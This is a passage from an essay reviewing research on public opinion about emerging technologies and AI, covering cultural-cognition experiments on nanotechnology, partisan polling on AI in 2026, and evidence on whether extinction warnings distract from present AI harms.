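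John Bullock, in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), found that people who received an adequate description of a policy relied on it at least as much as on their party's position. Party positions probably matter most on subjects people know little about, such as AI bills, which few voters have read.

### Frames and facts

A message about a technology can also divide people because of the use it describes. In April 2008 Kahan's team gave 1,600 Americans one of four versions of a made-up news story about nanotechnology. One version emphasised consumer goods, another government monitoring of pollution, a third companies that would profit from cleaning up the environment, and the fourth national defence against chemical and biological weapons. All four contained the same balanced paragraphs on risks and benefits.

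After reading about consumer goods, 49 percent of white men with hierarchical and individualistic values agreed that the risks were likely to be large, compared with 62 percent after reading about pollution monitoring. Around 60 percent of egalitarian communitarians agreed in both cases. The researchers had hoped that the story about profitable environmental clean-up would appeal to both groups, but it left them about as far apart as the story about consumer goods had.

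The story about weapons matters most for dual-use technology because it raised the perceived risk of nanotechnology more than any other story, even though it described a protective use. Kahan and his colleagues think the mention of chemical and biological attacks made readers anxious and that the anxiety spread to nanotechnology itself. The difference between this story and the one about consumer goods was only 0.2 points on a six-point scale. Still, officials who promote a technology by explaining how it protects the country may not reassure the public.

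In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen asked whether facts influence opinions more than framing does. One of their subjects was carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that might make energy cheaper but might also harm people's health. They found that citing scientific evidence in an argument made little difference. Facts also had no more influence on opinions than background factors such as people's values, and people who had already formed a clear opinion interpreted new facts in its favour. The arguments referred to studies only briefly, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a course or a long documentary.

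### Geoengineering

Geoengineering is large-scale intervention in the climate, such as using machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air or ships to whiten clouds so that they reflect more sunlight. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues used geoengineering to test whether people are more open to evidence of a problem when a solution appeals to them. They surveyed about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England.

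Participants first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon emissions. In another, scientists called for investment in geoengineering. The control group read about developers paying for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same scientific article and rated how sound it was. The article reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than researchers had thought.

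Egalitarian communitarians trusted the article more than hierarchical individualists did. This gap was smaller among readers of the geoengineering story than among readers of the emissions story, but about as large as in the control group. The geoengineering story therefore did not reduce the existing division. In the United States, the emissions story increased it. Kahan and colleagues reply that nobody in real life hears about climate science without also hearing about what to do, so the comparison between the two proposals is the one that matters. That is a fair point about campaigns, but it does not show that the geoengineering story reduces existing polarisation.

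The gap in trust also narrowed from both sides. Hierarchical individualists trusted the article more than their counterparts who read the emissions story, and egalitarian communitarians trusted it less, by a similar amount. Someone who wants a less divided public could count this as success, but someone who wants more people to accept climate science would welcome only the increase in trust. The gap in beliefs about climate change did not differ significantly between the groups of readers.

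### How well cultural cognition holds up

Kahan's nanotechnology experiments randomised the information people received but not their values, so they cannot rule out prior knowledge as the reason communitarians and individualists reacted differently. A woman who has read about asbestos may reasonably doubt assurances about nanoparticles, whatever her friends believe. If more communitarians than individualists know of such cases, the two groups will react differently without anyone protecting a group identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand make this argument about research on political reasoning in general in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020).

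The value scales may also simply measure political views. One of their statements is that the government interferes too much in everyday life, and people who agree with that would unsurprisingly dislike regulating industry. In Kahan's defence, the 2006 experiment found a significant split between individualists and communitarians but not between Republicans and Democrats, so the scales evidently detected something that party labels missed.

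Other researchers find that polarising reactions are rare. Alexander Coppock, who reanalysed the New Mexico experiment on legislators, argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that information usually moves different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, as it did with liberals and conservatives in Kahan's follow-up. Both sets of findings might hold if people are more likely to split when forming a first impression, as they were with nanotechnology, than when learning something new about a familiar issue such as the minimum wage. I know of no experiment that has tested this directly.

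In the geoengineering paper, Kahan and colleagues make the related claim that people who are good at analysing evidence often become more polarised, because they are better at finding support for their group's position. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand looked for this effect among people with strong number skills and did not find it, as they report in their 2023 paper, *No Association between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. Their result weakens this extension of the theory but does not affect the nanotechnology findings.

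The most telling evidence is that nanotechnology did not become as divisive as nuclear power or genetically modified organisms, although Kahan and Rejeski warned in 2009 that it was "poised to go down the same path". By the time of the geoengineering paper, Kahan's team described polarised risks as exceptions and pointed out that most risks, including those of power lines and antibiotics, never divide people into opposing camps. This version of the theory is more believable but predicts less, since it cannot be used to identify in advance which technologies will be the exceptions. The experiments probably show what could have happened to nanotechnology if prominent people with recognisable politics had taken sides.

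### How AI became a party matter for politicians

Prominent people have taken sides on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how this happened in American state legislatures. They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Lawmakers of both parties cooperated easily at first, partly because neither party had yet claimed the issue and most lawmakers deferred to nonpartisan experts.

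Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can end such cooperation. The parties may define the problem differently, for example as discrimination or as a threat to free speech. They may disagree about tools, since a study group is easier to agree on than fines. Lobbyists and campaigners whom only one party trusts may join the debate. And the bill may end up in a policy area where the parties already fight, such as civil rights. Legislators can avoid the last trigger by steering a bill toward a less contested area, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping".

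The paper's evidence comes from a small survey and three states, and the journal accepted the paper in September 2025, before the super PACs had spent most of their money. Later events fit parts of its argument. In Utah, early agreement on Doug Fiefia's bill ended when the White House objected. But Fiefia and the president belong to the same party, so politicians' divisions over AI do not always run between the parties.

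*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) draws on 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, and argues that parties are interpreting AI's effect on work in very different ways before anyone knows what the effect will be. In the United States, the left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new data centres. Speeches and bills are good evidence of what politicians think will win votes, but weak evidence that voters are divided in the same way.

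The political scientist Kyle Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 19*, a post in his newsletter, that AI has divided donors, party staff and strategists within each party, while most voters fit AI into loyalties they already had. For example, Reid Hoffman, a technology investor and Democratic donor, and Bernie Sanders backed the same side in 2024 but are far apart on AI. Saunders was answering the economist Arnold Kling, who predicts that Democrats will boo anyone who says something favourable about AI at their 2028 convention. Saunders thinks the division could spread to voters if AI visibly caused job losses, or if anger over data centres and electricity bills kept growing on the right.

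### Where voters divide over AI

Several polls from 2026 can be used to compare supporters of the two parties. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16 but names no sponsor. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) covers a New York Times/Siena poll from September 8–13. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup's panel of American workers, and Axios publishes the Harris Poll's yearly ranking of company reputations.

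| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI frequently at work (Bloom and Makridis) | 30% | 25% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% |
| Expect AI to harm their careers and wages (Axios) | 40% | 32% |
| View AI favourably (Saunders) | 20% | 33% |
| Oppose building data centres (Infobae) | 75% | 47% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 40% |

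Republicans and Democrats differ by only seven points on whether safety should come first, but by 36 points on whether President Trump is handling AI well, so much of the division is about Trump. Even among Republicans, 42 percent were unsure what they thought of his AI policy, so many could still be persuaded either way. In the Politico poll, the gap between the parties was wider on a pause in AI development.

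Democrats use AI more than Republicans because more of them have jobs in which people use it, and the difference has little to do with politics. Bloom and Makridis found that the difference became statistically insignificant when they compared workers with the same level of education, and that it reversed when they also accounted for occupation and industry.

Job fears are harder to explain this way. Bloom and Makridis found no clear difference between the parties through 2025, but a 4.2 percentage point gap by early 2026. Democrats are probably the more fearful group, as they are in the Harris poll. Bloom and Makridis suggest that beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than people's circumstances. One quarter's figure is weak evidence of a trend, and a few more quarters of data from the same panel would show whether the gap lasts.

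The Harris poll has the clearest sign of change over time. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Between those years, Trump returned to the White House and embraced the industry, so Republicans may have followed his lead while Democrats reacted against it. Saunders suspects that many Democrats dislike AI partly because they dislike its most visible backers, such as Elon Musk.

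Anthropic complicates this account. Its reputation differed by only one point between the parties, although it had publicly fought the Trump administration. If voters simply followed the president, Republicans should rate it well below Democrats. The dispute may have offset a shift toward Republicans like the one in other AI companies' reputations, but without an earlier score for Anthropic this is a guess. Voters did split sharply by party when Change Research asked about the dispute itself.

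Nearly half of Republicans joined most Democrats in opposing data centres, though for different reasons. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Democratic opponents cited the environment almost twice as often as Republican ones, who were more likely to express a general distrust of AI. The two groups can vote together for a local ban but might not agree on a law that addressed only one of these concerns.

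### Which party voters trust on AI

In the same New York Times/Siena poll, 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, called this result the poll's only silver lining for Republicans. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats on AI, based on interviews with 1,074 likely voters on September 16–17 and 20.

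Much of the contradiction is sampling error. The New York Times/Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters had a margin of error of 2.9 points on each figure, according to Fox 5 NY's *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink* (2026). The margin on the difference between two figures is larger, roughly five points here, so the true position could have been anywhere from a seven-point Republican lead to a three-point Democratic one.

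Opinion may also have changed between the polls. The New York Times and Siena finished interviewing on September 13, the day before Trump responded to growing anxiety about AI. That week he attacked AI "doomers" online, according to World Journal's *紐時民調：選民對處理AI議題信任度 共和黨領先民主黨*. Rasmussen interviewed voters afterwards. By the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that independents were siding with Democrats on AI and that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

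The results are most likely unstable because many voters trust neither party. About half said so when the October Ipsos poll gave them that option. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 82 percent picked a party, so many of them were probably choosing between two options they disliked. Small differences in wording or in the week's news can change these choices. Democrats may have been slightly ahead by October, but neither party had won most voters' trust on the issue.

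Republicans had the edge on AI even though voters in the New York Times/Siena poll preferred Democratic candidates for the House by almost nine points, so party loyalty alone does not explain the answers. Age and sex mattered more than on a typical party question. Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. Men preferred Republicans by 14 points, and women preferred Democrats by six.

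Party leaders had not split along party lines, which may explain why voters had not either. Infobae reports that neither party had a unified view on how, or whether, the federal government should regulate AI. Cues from party leaders can divide voters only if voters can tell what their party's position is. If the parties settle on opposite positions before the 2028 election, this theory predicts that the seven-point gap on safety will grow.

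### Remedies that researchers have tested on technology

Varying who delivers the message has the most direct support. In Kahan's 2007 experiment, the split over nanotechnology almost vanished when readers could find experts of both persuasions on each side. An agency could apply this finding by recruiting politically diverse scientists to argue for caution and an equally diverse group to argue for going ahead. One conservative scientist endorsing a regulation would not be enough, since readers might treat her as an exception. The experiment used invented experts and measured opinions immediately, and no one knows how long the effect lasts.

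Matching the message to people's values has worked less well. The geoengineering story left the public no more divided than a story about traffic lights, which is useful if the alternative is a story that divides people further. The attempt to please both camps with a story about profitable clean-up technology failed. Kahan and Rejeski concluded that the effects of framing are still largely unpredictable and wanted researchers to test messages in real scientific projects before anyone relied on them.

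Jacobson and colleagues suggest acting earlier, by keeping an issue away from committees and interest groups that would make it partisan. Their evidence is case studies, so nobody has shown that a bill handled this way did better than it otherwise would have.

### Remedies tested only on general politics

People expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone breaks this expectation. In September 2025, 1,983 American adults each chose a political issue that mattered to them and discussed it briefly with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and whether it agreed with the participant.

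Researchers measured the difference in warmth that people felt toward the two parties. The comparison group had talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced the difference by about 11 percent of its starting level, mainly because people felt warmer toward the other party. Talking to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by about 7 percent, mainly because people felt cooler toward their own party. Participants also thought the parties were closer together on the issue, but they did not change their own positions.

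At least four weeks later, 1,627 of them answered a second survey, and almost every effect had disappeared. But people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw themselves as further from their own party on the issue. The method resembles Kahan's reshuffled experts, since both break the link between who is speaking and what they are expected to say. The benefit of varied messengers on technology could therefore plausibly fade too, unless people kept encountering them.

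The effects of correcting false beliefs about the other side seem to last longer. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues found in *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans' Support for Partisan Violence* (2022) that people greatly overestimated how many of their opponents supported political violence. Telling them the true figure lowered their own support for it, and the effect was still detectable about a month later. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 treatments on more than 32,000 Americans and found that corrections of this kind reduced support for undemocratic practices more than most of the other treatments did.

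None of these corrections concerned technology, but they would suit AI better than many other issues. A correction works only if the truth is less alarming than what people believe, and on AI the parties' supporters are close on safety. A researcher could tell a random half of a sample that 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, then ask everyone about an AI bill that names a sponsor from the other party. A second survey a month later would show whether the correction's effect lasted longer than the chatbot's.

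## Whether warnings about new risks draw concern away from existing problems

Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether to worry first about the problems AI may cause in the future or those it causes now. Many who put present problems first also hold the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of human extinction lowers concern about immediate harms.

### The complaint about doomsday talk

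The complaint that warnings about future AI risks draw concern away from existing problems followed a series of such warnings in the spring of 2023. In March, an open letter called for a temporary halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to speak freely about its dangers. Later that month, leading AI scientists and company chiefs signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

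Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already answered Hinton, objecting to science fiction being presented as science and pointing to present risks that experts had been describing for years. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and two co-authors asked whether the signatories really believed that current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they wrote, the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once.

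The best-known argument that warnings about new risks distract from existing ones is a June 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that portraying AI as all-powerful encourages countries to race to develop it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objects that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. It counts the race to build AI weapons among the present dangers, so its criticism covers military as well as civilian uses. It asks governments to consult researchers who study AI's harms and the communities most at risk. The Marginal Revolution post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quoted this request as an example of "lameness".

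Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, were blunter in *Scientific American* later that year. They argued that the real threat was products already on sale, which had contributed to wrongful arrests, wider surveillance and fake pornography. They thought talk of extinction suited the companies selling such products.

These critics make two claims that need different support. The first is that harm people suffer now deserves attention before harm that may never come. The second, the distraction hypothesis, is that warnings about new risks draw concern away from existing problems. This hypothesis can be false even if the critics are right about priorities.

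*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument that talk of extinction from AI distracts from present harms. According to this argument, such talk does this because it increases hype and investment, helps executives who favour self-regulation to dominate debate, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.

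They found little evidence for any of the four effects. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the funding and the fear. They also doubt that the four effects together would cause much distraction, since attention to one danger can draw attention to others. But they accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing prejudice from training data might do little to stop a system from escaping control.

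Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter, so the team is not neutral. Concern about present harms has grown since 2023, but the team's evidence cannot rule out that it would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Only an experiment, or something close to one, could test this.

### Why others want attention for both

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024), a philosopher who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that *Nature*'s editors dismissed a warning from leading scientists, though they lacked the expertise to show that it was wrong. He applies a rule from risk management that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that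 cold would damage its seals.

Price also suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018, the median machine learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on human-level AI leading to an outcome as bad as extinction. If the researchers had overestimated the danger a thousandfold, it would still be 500 times Price's limit. Their figure is a guess about something that has never happened, but a sceptic would have to be very confident that AI is safe to put the risk below that limit.

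Price's rule gives governments a reason to investigate the risk of extinction, but it does not establish how regulators should divide their time between that risk and existing harms such as wrongful arrests. Price acknowledges that time and money are finite, and recommends that the same community work on both problems so that specialists do not duplicate work or miss things. Brauner and Chan go further in their 2023 TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

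The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether the two kinds of risk are separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption slowly weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. On this view, some of the harms Hanna and Bender list could be the early stages of the disaster Hinton fears.

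If she is right, much of the disagreement disappears, because the same measures would address both sides' concerns. But she describes how a collapse could happen without estimating how likely it is. She also treats present harms as important partly because of what they lead to, yet a wrongful arrest is an injustice to the person arrested whether or not it weakens civilisation.

There was a similar dispute over nanotechnology. In 2004 Eric Drexler, whose work had inspired the fear of grey goo, wrote with Chris Phoenix in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that self-copying machines were unnecessary and that military competition was the greater worry. The scare may also have helped people concerned about ordinary nanoparticles. The British government asked for its 2004 study amid headlines about grey goo, and much of the study dealt with nanoparticles. The order of events suggests that a far-fetched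 fear can draw officials' attention to a more immediate one, though the government might have asked for the study anyway.

### The finite pool of worry

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so that when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she used the idea to explain why concern about climate change dropped after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and again during the 2008 financial crisis. These two drops are weak evidence, because other things changed in those years too. The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test, because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry within a few weeks.

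Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, asked the same 1,858 people the same questions in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into Britain's lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

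People were talking much less about the climate, however. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that the sharing of links about climate change on Facebook in the United States fell by 80 percent in the spring of 2020.

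Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. They conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry. An earlier version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), also reports that people who became more worried about the virus tended to worry more about the climate.

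A danger that drops out of the news for years probably comes to seem less urgent. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worthy of action. Evensen's second survey came only a few months into the pandemic and concerned a subject on which most Britons had long since made up their minds. Opinions about biased algorithms are newer and may be easier to displace.

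Studies of war also mostly count against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compared surveys across the European Union from January 2022, just before the full-scale Russian invasion, and the following autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 member states, although Europe's record hot summer may have caused much of the rise. In *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures*, Rinscheid and Koos surveyed 5,438 Germans in 2022 and found that the war's economic effects did not make people less willing to support climate action.

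The war gave Ukrainians far more reason than Germans to set other worries aside. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 percent were very or rather worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 percent of those the war had affected least. The gap could mean that living through one disaster makes people more alert to others, but it could also arise because some people choose high numbers on any scale. Because there was only one survey, we don't know how worried these people were before the invasion.

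The strongest contrary evidence comes from an experiment that measured support for a policy rather than worry. In April 2022 YouGov asked more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries about fuel taxes. Reading a reminder of the climate crisis first raised support for the taxes by almost 12 percentage points. When the reminder also mentioned COVID-19 or the war in Ukraine, most of that gain disappeared. People may worry about several problems at once and still be unwilling to pay to address all of them.

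These tests differ from the AI dispute because a virus and climate change are largely separate problems, whereas extinction and biased decisions are both reasons to distrust the same technology. Sisco and colleagues (2020) found that news coverage of climate change and terrorism fell as coverage of the virus rose, while coverage of unemployment and the economy, which the virus was damaging, also rose. If AI follows this pattern, extinction warnings are more likely to take attention from housing or the climate than from other AI harms.

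### An experiment on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

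Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would sound alike across topics.

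Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits separately. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked only whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. They came to suspect that people answering that question were mixing up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third.

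As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the study's many tests.

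| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

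Six of the seven changes are increases, and only one of those increases is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, equivalent to about four in ten participants each answering one point lower. It just misses the usual 0.05 threshold after adjustment for the number of tests, but would have passed easily without it. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the unadjusted threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

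The third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 among those participants is unlikely. Chance is the simplest explanation for the difference, but there are others. Half of the second group were British, and everyone in that group rated one randomly chosen example of each kind of risk, whereas participants in the third experiment rated all the examples. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can check whether Britons reacted differently from Americans.

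The drop might also be real but reflect comparison rather than distraction. The question asked how significant a harm would be if it occurred, and almost any harm seems smaller next to the end of humanity. Someone who rates biased hiring software lower for that reason may want the government to deal with it as much as before.

The researchers also asked participants how important other societal issues were, whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, and what AI policies they supported, but their article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact. The answers on societal issues would show whether fear of AI reduces concern about subjects such as poverty or the climate, which the pandemic studies suggest is the more likely loss.

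In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. That is a fair summary, and more careful than the article's title. Participants came from Prolific, a survey site, and rated the risks just after reading the headlines. The experiments show that reading five headlines does not reduce people's concern about present harms. Years of coverage might have a larger effect, and participants rated each risk separately, without having to choose which should come first.

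### Money, lawmakers' time and the press

Warnings could also distract from existing problems without changing anyone's opinion. A reporter who spends a day on a story about extinction cannot spend it on wrongful arrests, even if her readers care about both. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, concluding that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to public agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

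Data on this question are scarce and mostly come from 2023. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of internet searches, grants and legislation from that year. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the spring warnings. Searches for copyright rose too, but a statistical model estimated that interest in extinction slightly reduced them. The model controlled for general interest in AI, which drives both kinds of search, but assumed that they had no other common cause. That assumption is unlikely to hold, so the result is weak evidence either way. Searches also measure what the public looks for, which may differ from what editors print.

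Funders do not seem to have abandoned critics of AI's existing harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Foundations may have decided on some of these grants before the extinction statement, and nobody has compared them with funding for research on extinction risk.

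Policymakers addressed both new risks and existing problems in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as tests of the most powerful models. At the international AI summit that Britain held days later, three of the four discussions of risks concerned extreme dangers, and the other concerned democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government said that other international and national processes were better placed to handle present harms.

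In California, existing dangers may instead have drawn concern away from future ones, and they gave Governor Newsom an argument for rejecting a law on future risks. In September 2024 he signed several bills against deepfakes and other AI fakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm, partly because, he argued, smaller models could prove just as dangerous.

Policy since 2025 has been less favorable to people who put present harms first. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the federal standards agency's guidance on AI risk. It also called for testing whether advanced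 models endanger national security.

These governments kept some of their work on future risks but dropped some on present harms, as the critics had feared. Warnings about extinction are an unlikely cause of the American change, because the Trump administration was cutting diversity programmes in every field, not just AI. It had also revoked Biden's order, including its safety tests. The warnings are a more plausible cause in Britain, where an institute that grew out of a summit on extreme risks kept those risks in its remit and dropped bias, though ministers may simply have been following Washington.

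After Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared in April 2025, Narayanan, who had co-written the reply to the extinction statement, wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had come to think so more than a year earlier. He saw no harm to individual opinion or to the work of campaign coalitions, and thought that since Biden's order the two camps had often gained from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind is useful evidence because he had a reason to resist it, but he wrote before the American plan came out.

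### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas, who feared that policymakers would discount experts who quarrel in public, propose a way for the two camps to cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people who disagree about fundamental principles agree on a particular rule, each for their own reasons. For example, a campaigner against biased hiring software and a researcher who fears rogue AI could both support a law that lets outsiders inspect powerful systems.

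In a 2019 article on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the two camps have more in common than a rule that suits both. They wrote that technology can be path dependent, meaning that decisions made now may limit later choices. A government that gives up the power to inspect today's systems may struggle to regain it. Their argument gives people who worry about the future a reason to join present disputes, though it offers less to people who think the future danger is imaginary.

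Some evidence from climate and energy policy supports Stix and Maas. *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* reports an experiment in which people in six European countries judged identical proposals. Some were told the proposals would limit climate change, others that they would secure energy supplies. Average support did not differ significantly between the two versions, although the reason mattered more to some groups than to others. A proposal can therefore keep its average support when its advocates change the reason they give for it. The experiment does not show whether people will work with someone whose reasons they despise.

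Disagreement over the reasons for a policy can divide people who support it, as happened with the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and called for ways to label AI-generated material, which they had also wanted. They replied that they agreed with some of its recommendations, but that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these.

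The two camps cooperated better in 2025, when child-safety groups, musicians' representatives and campaigners on extreme risks all fought a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Days before the Senate vote, Senator Cruz agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten the freeze to five years and exempt laws protecting children and artists. This would have given the child-safety groups and musicians much of what they wanted, and the campaigners on extreme risks nothing. Child-safety advocates objected that the exemptions were too weak to rely on, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal. The groups stayed united, but partly because the offer was poor.

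California's SB 53 shows that groups concerned with new risks and groups concerned with existing problems can get a law passed together. Its sponsors included the Secure AI Project, which works on extreme risks, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. The law made large developers publish their safety plans and began planning for a public computing centre where researchers without much money could study and build AI. It thus contained a provision for each partner, a bargain that goes further than agreeing on one rule for different reasons.

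A broader coalition formed that October around a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. The preamble listed lost livelihoods and civil liberties alongside extinction. Hinton signed, as did Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Signing takes little effort and does not oblige anyone to spend money or votes on another signatory's cause. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation and that campaigners should lead with harms closer to people's lives.

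Opponents of state AI rules have since learned to make concessions to one group of the rules' supporters and not others. Trump's December 2025 order asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but not child-safety laws. Parents' groups therefore had less to lose from it than campaigners on extreme risks.

Combining the two agendas in one bill has not protected it from opposition either. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah would have made large developers publish plans for protecting children and for preventing catastrophes. The White House opposed the bill, although two months earlier it had been willing to spare standalone child-safety laws.

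## Which messages about AI change opinion, and for how long

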